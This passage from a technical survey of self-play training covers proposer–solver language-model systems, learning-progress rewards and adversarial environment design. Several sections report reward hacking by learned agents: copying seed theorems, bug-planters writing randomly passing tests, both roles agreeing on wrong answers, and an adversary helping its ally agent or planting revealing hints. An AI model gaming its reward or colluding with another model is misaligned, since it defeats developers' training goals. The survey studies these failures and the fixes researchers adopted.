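Other systems differ in how far they separate the roles. At one end, a single model plays both roles under different prompts, as in Absolute Zero, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* and *Search Self-play*. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) argues that sharing one model is an advantage. Its proposer writes an optimization problem in words, along with the equations and code that solve it, and its solver must reconstruct the equations and code from the description alone. Practice in either role should therefore help with the other, much as it did for PopuLoRA's teachers.

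Systems such as R-Zero fall in the middle, because they start two models from the same base and train them separately. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that call software tools. One model writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call, and the other has to produce the call. The researchers found that the roles needed separate weights to avoid conflicts in learning, particularly when both can produce a wide range of outputs and earn different rewards. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the two roles in Absolute Zero also interfere with each other. When they trained Absolute Zero only on its solutions, its average score fell by 1.4 points, so training the proposer had added little.

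These findings suggest that the benefit of sharing weights depends on how much the two jobs have in common, but few researchers have tested both arrangements. *CompassPlay* allows either arrangement and uses shared weights for its coding experiments. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) keeps the weights separate and notes that sharing them is possible but untested.

Separate weights do not guarantee steady progress. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *J-Zero* that R-Zero and a related method got worse after two rounds of training. Their own system also has a separate Challenger and Solver, but it kept improving for at least ten rounds. They attribute this mainly to a third model, a judge that scores the answers and is trained along with the other two. Some of the judge's training data labels the Solver's answers as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has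 practised answering. This labelling would make no sense if one network played both roles. Even with separate roles, PopuLoRA's results suggest that the difference in answer quality may be small in some domains.

*DARC* (2026) uses a simple model to explain why training a proposer and a solver together can be unstable. The solver has an ability φ, each question has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(τ − φ)). A proposer aiming for a solve rate of one half should choose questions with τ equal to φ. If the solver's ability then rises by 1, it solves those same questions 73% of the time, so the proposer has to choose harder ones. Each role's progress changes what the other should do, whether or not they share weights.

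PopuLoRA separates the roles the most, with several learners in each. The separation is still incomplete because all the adapters share the same frozen model, so they start with the same knowledge and probably many of the same blind spots.

### When both roles gain and nothing improves

Firms can keep prices high without making an agreement, because each does better when none of them starts a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. A proposer and a solver might do something similar by settling into an exchange that earns both of them good rewards but teaches the model nothing useful.

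The single adapter's proposer writes easy problems because it has failed to find harder ones, although this can look like collusion with the solver. With the penalty for wrong answers, the two roles' combined reward is highest when the solver is always right. But all of that reward goes to the solver, and training credits each role only with its own reward, so the proposer gains nothing from problems the solver always gets right.

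*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. It used a single model with two prompts, and the task was to predict the output of Python programs. In some runs, the solver's reward was the share of its attempts that agreed with each other, whether or not they were right. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, even on problems the solver never got right. So if all the attempts gave the same wrong answer, both roles earned the maximum of 1.

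This outcome occurred in training when the researchers removed a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers agreed with one another almost completely, and almost none were correct. With the filter in place, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67%, even though the solver's reward still did not use the correct answer.

The filter also mattered when the solver's reward did depend on the correct answer. Without it, the training set filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, and accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards that Pu and colleagues tried. Every filtered run learned. The same model played both roles in all these runs, so shared weights alone do not make training collapse. But a filter of this kind does not keep problems hard. PopuLoRA's single adapter had a similar filter and still drifted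 towards trivial programs.

Learning can also stop when only one role benefits. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes how a bug-planter could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the repairer does. This gives the bug-planter nearly its highest possible average reward. The repairer earns 1 for a success and loses 1 for a failure, so it averages −0.6 and has no way to improve. Requiring tests to give consistent results does not prevent this, because a test could compute its result from the text of the repair. The result would then be the same every time for a given repair, but still arbitrary.

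This trick would work equally well against a separate repairer, so splitting the roles between two models would not prevent it. The paper recommends basing tasks on large amounts of real code and keeping the bug-planter's behaviour close to what its original instructions produce, so that it does not learn its best strategy.

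## What changes when the teacher is rewarded for the student's progress?

A model that plants bugs for another model to repair, and is rewarded based on the solve rate, can earn a high reward with a test that passes at random, even though the repairer learns nothing from it. Some systems instead reward the model that sets the tasks when the solver improves. The task-setter then gets no reward for the solver's failures themselves, which makes it the clearest example of a second learner that is not a rival.

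### What the solve rate leaves out

The solve rate is a reasonable guide to how strongly a task will change the solver. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that GRPO's updates tend to be strongest when the solver succeeds on half its attempts at a task.

However, a large update is not necessarily useful. A question that asks the solver to guess the result of a coin toss may have a solve rate of one half, but there is no skill to learn. *INFUSER* points out that a question can also look hard because its wording is ambiguous, it does not match its source document, or its answer key is wrong. Even sound questions with the same solve rate can exercise different skills, only some of which may matter for the developer's goal.

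### Learning progress as a reward

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of rewarding progress to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Its teacher picks tasks from a fixed list. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's score on a task since the student last practised it, so it earns 15 if the score rises from 40 to 55. It earns nothing for tasks the student has mastered or cannot begin to do, and nothing on average when the task is guessing coin tosses. The rewards for each task add up to the final score minus the first one, so the teacher cannot increase its total by letting the student forget a task and learn it again.

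In practice, the teacher chose tasks by how much the student's score had recently changed, whether the score rose or fell, so that it returned to tasks the student was forgetting. Matiisen and colleagues tested this teacher on a five-stage course of mazes in Minecraft. An agent that trained only on the last stage made no progress, while the automatic curriculum did about as well as one designed by hand.

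In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) considered measuring progress on the final task. They noted that this signal is noisy and usually takes too much computation, and that a model early in training may not be able to improve on the final task at all. So they used signals that take less computation, such as how much the model's error on an example falls after it trains on that example.

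### Testing the student before and after

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measures progress on the real goal, despite the computation this takes. Its system, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, as teacher and student. The goal is to solve competition problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning almost nothing to learn from. The teacher never sees these problems. It writes other problems, with answers, for the student to practise on.

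In each round, the teacher writes four sets of 64 problems. Four copies of the student train briefly on each set and then attempt 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for a set X is

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before,

averaged over the four copies. If the student solved one of the 64 hard problems before training and three afterwards, for example, the reward would be about 0.03. The student then returns to its earlier weights, so the next sets start from the same point. When the average reward over three rounds passes 0.01, which is less than one extra problem in 64, one of the improved copies becomes the new student.

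Sundaram and colleagues tested each trained teacher by training new students on 128 of its questions together with the hard problems. They did the same with teachers trained on Absolute Zero's solve-rate reward. The table shows the share of unseen hard problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts. HARP, like MATH, is a collection of competition problems.

| Training material | MATH | HARP |
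|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus questions from a solve-rate teacher | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus questions from a progress teacher | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Plus 128 real questions from MATH | 21.8% | 11.9% |

Giving the students four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem, with no extra questions, raised the score only to 12.4%. The progress teachers' questions came close to matching real ones. Their advantage over the solve-rate teachers is less certain, because there were only three solve-rate teachers and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points on MATH. Students learned little or nothing from the questions of one of the three.

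The solve-rate teachers' questions were also much more alike. A set of 128 contained an estimated 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for the progress teachers and 35 for the untrained model. Sixty-four versions of one question can all have an ideal solve rate, but a student would probably learn less from them than from a varied set.

A question can evidently be useful even if its answer key is wrong, at least for a student that starts with almost no successes. Another language model judged that 36.5% of the progress teachers' questions had correct answers, compared with 55.5% of the solve-rate teachers'.

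### Comparing gradients

*CompassPlay* uses gradients in its reward to estimate progress without training any copies of the solver. The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to a proposed task, and g_ref its gradient on solutions to a set of reference problems that represent the developer's goal. If the solver takes a small step of size η on the proposed task, its loss on the reference problems falls by approximately

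η (g · g_ref),

where g · g_ref is the inner product, found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients,

(g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Suppose a network has only two weights and g_ref is (1, 0). Four tasks might all have a solve rate of one half, so that Absolute Zero's formula gives 0.5 for each, and still differ in their gradients:

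| Task | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| C | (0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

Training on C doesn't affect the solver's performance on the reference problems, and training on D makes it worse. The inner product ranks A above B because A's gradient is longer, even though A mostly changes a weight that is irrelevant to the reference problems. A proposer rewarded by the inner product could double its reward by finding a task with gradient (6, 8), which is no better aligned with the reference gradient than A's. The cosine removes this incentive because it ignores the gradient's length.

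The cosine also discards some information, since a fixed-size step on A would reduce the reference loss more than the same step on B. But when the researchers ran a variant of the method once with each reward, the cosine did better late in training, averaging 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the inner product. The inner product had led on mathematics until about step 160.

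For the main experiment, the researchers took Absolute Zero's training loop, with one 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The model did not train on these problems, and the proposer never saw them. Tasks still had to have a solve rate between 0 and 1 to earn the new reward. Average scores late in training were:

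| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Training on solutions only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The gradient reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs of each. The mathematics gain is uncertain because scores with the gradient reward varied between runs by about as much. Only the gradient reward used the 32 reference problems, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information about the goal.

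INFUSER uses a similar cosine, adjusted for the way its optimizer scales each step, to train a model that writes questions from science textbooks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the solver's average mathematics score rose by 7.2 points, compared with 2.6 when the question-writer stayed fixed. But the estimate needs enough reference problems. With a smaller model and only 100 or 200 reference problems, the solver did slightly worse than with a fixed question-writer. *Optimsyn* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to a model that writes rubrics, which another model follows to produce questions and answers.

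### When the proposer copies the reference

A proposer rewarded for the solver's progress can still exploit the way a developer measures that progress. *CompassPlay* found this when it applied its method to Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It used separate models as proposer and solver and aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new one. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the seed.

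The easiest way for the proposer to match a gradient is to copy the seed theorem, which gives a cosine similarity close to 1 even though the solver has already proved that theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals shared more than 80% of their symbols and words with their seeds. In an earlier round, 77.5% were exact copies apart from the names of theorems and variables, compared with 0.3% under a solve-rate reward.

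To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

cosine × (1 − J).

J is the number of distinct symbols and words that appear in both theorems, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. A renamed copy with a cosine of 1 and J = 0.9 earns 0.1, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.6 and J = 0.3 earns 0.42. From round 60 on, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5%.

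With this correction, the solver proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the solve-rate reward. It took 2,787 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) instead of 4,652, or 40% fewer. After 150 rounds, though, the solver had proved only slightly more targets with the correction (2,031) than with the solve-rate reward (2,010). New proofs were coming slowly by then, so a lead of 21 targets was equivalent to 57 rounds of training. The researchers ran each method only once.

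The novelty factor could not have produced the gain alone. Over most of the first 115 rounds, the combined reward was ahead of the solve-rate reward by an average of 13.6 theorems, while novelty alone was behind it by 7.9. The cosine alone was ahead by 3.1 despite the copying, so the copies seem to have wasted practice without damaging the solver.

Sundaram and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that a teacher often copied any sample questions it saw, so they left them out of its instructions. *INFUSER* also withholds its reference questions from the question-writer. In one of its experiments, a model trained directly on the 800 reference questions scored 86.5% on them, but only 38.4% on other questions from the same source. The model trained on generated questions scored 41.9% on the reference questions and 39.2% on the others. A teacher that leaked the reference questions could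 therefore earn a large reward for progress that was mostly memorisation.

### The cost of measuring progress

Measuring the solve rate takes almost no extra compute, because the solver's attempts already provide it. SOAR, by contrast, has to train 16 copies of the student for every update to the teacher. Each full run took 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or at least 1,500 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters.

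*CompassPlay* built its own version of SOAR and found that 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 rounds with the gradient reward took 95. Its version of SOAR also finished with lower scores than the untrained model. That version ran once, for a tenth as many rounds as the original allowed, and differed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR uses than of how well it works.

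Comparing gradients takes much less compute, but each training step still took 222 seconds with the gradient reward, compared with 163 with Absolute Zero's reward. After 40 GPU-hours of training, Absolute Zero's reward was ahead on coding and mathematics. After 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, a smaller lead than after an equal number of training steps.

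*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries a compromise for software repair. In a preliminary test of ordinary self-play, 50 of 63 generated bugs gave the student no learning signal, mostly because every attempt failed. The paper therefore adds a stronger, fixed model that attempts the same bugs. The bug-planter is rewarded if this model succeeds clearly more often than the student, which suggests that the student still has something to learn. After three rounds, the student solved 31.7% of a standard set of repair tasks, compared with 29.9% when it had the stronger model's help but the bug-planter kept its solve-rate reward. The new reward measures the student's room for improvement rather than its actual progress. It still partly conflicts with that progress, because the bug-planter earns nothing for a bug once the student matches the stronger model on it.

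### What remains of competition

In SOAR, each role can change the other's payoff. The teacher's questions affect what the student learns, and the student's learning determines the teacher's reward.

The teacher's and student's rewards are only partly aligned, because the student is rewarded for matching the teacher's answers and not for solving the hard problems. Suppose the student answers 90% of one set of questions correctly but learns nothing from it, and answers 40% of another set correctly but improves on the hard problems. The first set gives the student more reward, and the second gives the teacher more. The student cannot act on this difference because it does not choose the questions. The rewards could also conflict on a single question if the student learned to reproduce a wrong answer from the teacher. The student would get more reward but might get worse at the hard problems,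 which would reduce the teacher's reward.

A teacher rewarded for a student's progress also earns less when the student is already good. In one SOAR run, the teacher's reward fell each time an improved student replaced the old one, then recovered as the teacher found new questions. In INFUSER, the question-writer's reward dropped close to zero within about 20 rounds, but it rose when the researchers froze the solver. A falling teacher reward therefore doesn't by itself show that the teacher and student are rivals. SOAR's teacher also has no incentive to hold the student back to earn more later, because each round's reward reinforces only that round's questions.

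The teacher and student are separate learners in SOAR, INFUSER and the Lean experiment, while one network plays both roles in the coding experiment. SOAR's 16 student copies are in something like a contest for places, because SOAR keeps at most one each round, taken from the group that trained on the most successful set. But no copy is rewarded for outscoring the others.

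## Is adversarial environment design a contest?

SOAR rewards its teacher more when its student improves. In PAIRED, the maze-building method of Dennis and colleagues, the builder gets more reward the further the learner falls behind a second agent, so the builder's and learner's objectives are opposed. Most later methods drop the second agent and replace the builder with a program that sorts mazes by a score, which leaves only one learner.

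### Three ways to choose a level

Unsupervised environment design starts from an environment that the developer has only partly specified. In a maze, the developer fixes how the agent moves and what counts as reaching the goal, but not where the walls go. In a walking task, the terrain might be left open. These open features are the free parameters, and one complete setting of them is a level. During training, a setter chooses the levels. The aim is a learner that copes with levels it has never seen. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developer knows that the objects can lie anywhere, but cannot list every possible pile.

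Suppose a setter has three levels to choose from. The reference agent is a capable agent whose return indicates what is achievable. Regret is the reference agent's return minus the learner's.

| Level | Reference agent's return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A minimax adversary, which minimises the learner's return, picks the impossible level, from which the learner can learn nothing, while a setter that maximises regret picks the instructive one. Domain randomization ignores both returns and chooses levels at random, so each level gets a third of the training. It also rarely produces structure, since randomly placed walls seldom form anything like a maze.

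Dennis and colleagues connect these setters to old rules for decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. The maximin rule, which corresponds to the minimax adversary, selects A because its worst score is higher. The minimax regret rule selects B because it falls short of the best available score by at most 1, while A can fall short by 100. The researchers prove that if successes and failures have clearly separate scores, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret always selects such a policy. Maximin and random choice do not guarantee this.

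### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best attainable return in a newly built maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. Each round of training has four steps:

1. **Build.** The adversary fills a grid of 169 free squares. It places the starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. **Attempt.** The learner, which the paper calls the protagonist, and the antagonist each try the maze several times. Both see only a small area around them.
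3. **Compare.** The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return. If the antagonist scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the learner scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the adversary to increase the regret, and adjusts both agents to do better in the maze.

An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T, receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, so faster solutions score higher. If the learner fails, a maze that the antagonist solves in a tenth of the available time gives a regret of 0.91, while one that it solves in half the available time gives 0.55. Because the adversary is rewarded for regret, it does best with the easiest maze that the learner cannot solve. Once the learner masters that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

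Dennis and colleagues tested the trained learners on mazes that people had designed. On two of the hardest, the learners reached the goal in the following shares of attempts:

| Setter during training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained learners. The differences were small on easy tests, such as grids with a few scattered blocks.

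In another experiment, an adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. When allowed to push at full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it later coped better with changes in mass and friction.

### Zero-sum in effect

Let L be the learner's return and A the antagonist's. In the algorithm as Dennis and colleagues write it, the learner's payoff is L − A, while the adversary and the antagonist each receive A − L. Since the adversary and the antagonist have identical payoffs, they can count as one player. That player's payoff and the learner's always add up to zero.

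*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler version in which the learner and the antagonist each train on their own returns, L and A, and only the adversary receives A − L. These payoffs no longer cancel out. On the easy level in the table, for example, the learner gets 1.0 and the adversary gets 0, while on the instructive level the learner gets 0.3 and the adversary gets 0.6.

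But the incentives are the same as before. Hold the level and the antagonist fixed, and suppose the learner changes its policy so that its return goes from L to L′. With the antagonist's return subtracted, the change is worth

(L′ − A) − (L − A) = L′ − L,

which is also what it is worth without the subtraction. A cancels because nothing the learner does in the maze affects the antagonist's attempts. The learner therefore has the same best replies under either payoff. By the same argument, the antagonist can receive A instead of A − L. The adversary's payoff has to remain A − L, because its choice of level affects both returns. The simpler version is therefore strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game between the learner and the other two.

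This result concerns the agents' incentives, not how fast they learn. Dennis and colleagues found that agents learned to solve longer mazes when trained on their own returns than when trained on regret, perhaps because the other agent's luck adds noise to the regret. But the settings that did best in tests on unfamiliar mazes trained the agents on regret. The researchers also spread the subtraction over the steps of an episode, so an agent that finished early lost less. This rewarded speed, so the equivalence is only approximate in those runs.

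If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist could not do better even by changing together, the learner's worst-case regret is as low as any policy could make it. If the equilibrium only means that none of the three could do better by changing alone, the learner is still at least as good as the antagonist on every level. Regret cannot be positive on the levels the adversary chooses, because the learner could bring it to zero by copying the antagonist. It cannot be positive on any other level either, because the adversary would switch to that level. As with Alice and Bob, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

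### Why the conflict spares the learner

The learner and the adversary in PAIRED are in complete conflict by the local test. On any fixed level, easy or hard, with a fixed antagonist, each point the learner gains lowers the adversary's reward by one point.

R-Zero discourages impossible tasks by giving its two roles a common interest on hard questions. PAIRED leaves the interests opposed but, as long as returns are never negative, limits the adversary's reward to the antagonist's return. This limit is zero on the impossible level and 0.9 on the instructive level, where the antagonist achieved that return. The adversary is therefore rewarded for the learner's failures only when a better return was possible.

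### How the alliance can fail

The adversary can also raise the regret by helping its ally, the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes an unsuccessful trial by Dennis and colleagues in which the adversary varied the resistance of a robot's joints during each episode. The adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart, and it applied stronger forces to the learner while making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never established how it told them apart, but the agents may have learned to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was in control. In their published robot experiment, the adversary could not favour the antagonist in this way because it saw only the time step and both agents received the same forces.

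Even when both agents play the same level, that level can have high regret without the learner being able to learn from it. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained PAIRED on a car-racing game. The adversary settled on simple tracks that the antagonist drove well and the learner drove badly. The gap between the agents kept earning the adversary a reward, so it had no incentive to change the tracks. After five million steps, the learner still could not get round a simple circular track.

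Mediratta and colleagues had the learner imitate the antagonist, much as Bob imitates Alice in Plappert and colleagues' robot-arm experiments. They also tried rewarding more varied behaviour and replacing the adversary's training with a search over levels. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or beat the leading alternatives in mazes and car racing.

An antagonist can also be too weak to show what is possible on a level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested PAIRED on mazes where the agent may need to use a key. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the learner, so if neither has learned to use a key, both fail and the estimated regret is close to zero. The adversary then gets little reward for building levels that require a key, and the learner did extremely poorly on test mazes that required one. In the paper's ordinary mazes,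 PAIRED did about as well as training on random levels, so its early advantage may have depended on details of the set-up.

### Sorting levels instead of training an opponent

*PACE* (2026) presents Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) as a way to avoid the inefficiency of training an antagonist. PLR doesn't train a level-builder either. A program generates random levels, the learner attempts them, and the program stores the highest-scoring ones for the learner to practise on again.

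The original score was the size of the learner's errors in predicting its own return. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with closer estimates of regret. One of these, MaxMC, uses the learner's highest return so far on a level in place of the antagonist's return, then subtracts the return the learner now predicts. If the learner's best return is 0.9 and it now predicts 0.3, the score is 0.6.

Jiang and colleagues also introduced a robust form of PLR, which uses new random levels only for scoring and updates the learner only on replayed ones. They analysed PLR as a game between a learner and two teachers, one that maximises regret and one that picks levels at random. Suppose a share q of the training levels comes from the regret-maximising teacher, and returns vary over a range of width B. At an equilibrium, the learner's worst-case regret is within

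2B(1 − q)

of the lowest possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1, so that B is 1, this margin is 1 when q is one half, which guarantees nothing. It falls to 0.2 when q is 0.9, and to zero when all training uses the regret-maximising teacher's levels. In theory, then, the learner becomes more robust by training on less data. The robust form also did better than the original on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks.

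ACCEL extends PLR by making small random changes to high-scoring levels, such as moving a wall, and keeping the new versions that also score well. Levels can therefore become complex through many small steps, whereas PLR finds a complex level only when one is generated by chance.

POET, an earlier method, evolves terrain for a simulated two-legged walker alongside a population of agents that learn to cross it. According to Dennis and colleagues, POET tests every agent on each new terrain and discards terrains using a reward threshold that the developer sets by hand. They describe POET's terrain generators as minimax adversaries, but the threshold can screen out terrain that no agent can cross. For comparison with PAIRED, they trained populations of agents and minimax adversaries, which worked about as well as training on random levels. This setup only approximated POET, so the result is weak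 evidence of how POET itself would have done.

### Is anyone left to compete?

A chess program with fixed rules is an opponent even though it doesn't learn, because it chooses the moves that are worst for the other side. Likewise, a PLR program that replays the levels with the highest regret acts as a regret-maximising adversary would, and in the game that Jiang and colleagues analyse, its payoff is opposed to the learner's. But this payoff exists only in the analysis. The program has no weights that a reward could update, so no other learner loses when the learner improves. The same is true of ACCEL, which mutates levels at random and uses a fixed rule to decide which ones to keep.

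POET trains many learners, but it rewards each one for crossing terrain, not for another learner's failure. It can also drop terrains from its population, but a terrain has no return to maximise.

There is no conflict when levels are chosen at random, yet researchers often describe the whole field as a game between two players. *DiscoGen* (2026), for example, describes an adversary that proposes tasks and a student that solves them, whichever of several objectives the adversary uses. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) even calls the game zero-sum, while treating random choice as an adversary with a constant payoff. Such an adversary is not a rival, because its payoff doesn't depend on how well the student does.

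### Sampling by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues also questioned whether the scores in PLR and ACCEL measure regret. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across the success rates of a learner that PLR had trained to steer a simulated robot. They then compared each level's scores with its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on that level. Learnability is the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p.

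MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. A second common score correlated weakly with learnability but also gave high values to levels the learner had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the learner predicted its own return poorly because the robot could see little of its surroundings.

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, uses the success rate directly. By default, it tests the learner on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The learner then trains for 50 updates on an equal mixture of these and new random levels before the program selects again. If the learner's returns in the earlier table are success rates, learnability is 0 for the easy and impossible levels and 0.21 for the instructive one. The method therefore avoids impossible levels without a reference agent.

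To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and measured each learner's success on the ones it found hardest. On this test, Sampling For Learnability did better than PLR and training on random levels in single-robot navigation and two kinds of grid world. It also did better than ACCEL in navigation and in Minigrid, the standard maze environment. But on hand-designed Minigrid mazes, most methods did about equally well.

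In another comparison, the researchers scored levels by 1 − p, the learner's failure rate, and used only levels they knew to be solvable. This score is close to true regret, and it worked as well as learnability in single-robot navigation. When they also allowed impossible levels, the score performed poorly because it favoured those levels. Checking that levels are solvable can therefore replace part of what the antagonist does, without a second learner. The result also suggests that regret was a sound objective in this environment and that the problem was how it was estimated.

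If p(1 − p) were a setter's reward, the setter and the learner would be in conflict on the easier levels. Here the formula only sorts levels, so nobody competes with the learner. In this form, the method needs tasks with a clear success or failure. It also relies on random generation, which may hardly ever produce a valid level when there are very many possible settings.

### When regret stops being useful

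Even a perfect measure of regret can leave a learner stuck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1 and missing it earns −1. The learner can only guess, so its average return is 0, while an agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1 on each maze, and no training can reduce it on both.

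Suppose the setter can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, even if the learner always fails. A regret-maximising setter therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the learner may never learn to solve ordinary ones. The setter and learner are at an equilibrium, even though the learner could still improve on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

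Sampling by learnability has the same weakness in this example. A learner that guesses at random solves each T-maze half the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.25, its highest possible value.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving a series of games instead of one. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, first trains the learner on the levels with the highest regret. It then holds the learner's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise on those levels, removes every level the learner cannot tell apart from them, and maximises regret over the rest. Each repetition keeps the earlier guarantee on worst-case regret and can improve the learner elsewhere.

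One test of ReMiDi was a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the learner can see which one, and a right or wrong choice earns 1 or −1. On others the answer is hidden, and the choice earns 10 or −10. Guessing on a hidden level earns an average of 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7. A correct choice would earn 10, so the regret is about 19.7. On a visible level the regret can never exceed 2. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed on visible ones. ReMiDi did just as well on hidden levels and always chose correctly on visible ones.

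The researchers built these tests to show the problem. They say the problem has rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level and partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier set of levels. This is easy to compute in a small game but may be impractical in a complex one.

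### Environments for language models

For language models, a level can be a whole program. Yang and colleagues describe several systems that generate such environments. OMNI-EPIC writes the code for an environment, and another model checks whether it is novel and learnable. Agent World Model, from 2026, generates environments with a database, tools and criteria for success. These systems supply and filter tasks, but do not train the generator to exploit a learner's weaknesses.

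Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, do train the generator. One language model plays both roles. As designer, it writes a game or a set of simulated tools as a Python program, together with a hint. As agent, it attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimated regret is

average return with the hint − average return without it.

The model with a hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. In one environment that involved tuning an audio signal, the averages were 0.65 and 0.30, a regret of 0.35.

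The designer's full reward gives regret a weight of 0.4, counting negative regret as zero, and difficulty a weight of 0.6. The difficulty term is highest when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts without the hint, and falls steadily outside that range. If the return with the hint stays the same, the designer's reward therefore falls when the agent improves at any win rate above 40%. Below 40%, the agent's improvement lowers the regret term but raises the difficulty term. In practice, the same model weights produce the returns with and without the hint, so learning may raise both. If they rose from 0.65 and 0.30 to 0.85 and 0.50, regret would stay at 0.35.

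The designer also writes the hint, which gives it another way to help an ally. It could hide a password that only the hint reveals, which would produce high regret but teach the agent nothing. Liu and colleagues tell the designer not to reveal the exact answer, but in one of their examples the hint nearly did, and it raised the average return from 0 to 1. The difficulty part of the reward discourages this, because a win rate of zero without the hint is far outside the target range.

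Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the designer's games raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on an existing collection of 400 hand-built environments raised it to 53.0. When the researchers instead rewarded the designer for environments where the agent's results differed most from its recent average, the score reached 55.9. Regret alone may not explain the 2.4-point difference between the two rewards, since the higher-scoring version also included the difficulty target.

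In smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the estimated regret was negative for long stretches of training because the hints often misled the agent. The difficulty target probably provided most of the training signal in those periods. Both models still improved by more than five points.

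## Do the members of a population compete?

Population-based training (PBT) changes which learners continue training, whereas environment design changes the tasks a learner trains on. In basic PBT, the members of a population compete for places, but no member can affect another's score. In some other systems, the members also play games against each other, and developers train some of them to beat one particular opponent.

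### One round of population-based training

Jaderberg and colleagues described PBT in 2017 as a loop that every member runs in parallel:

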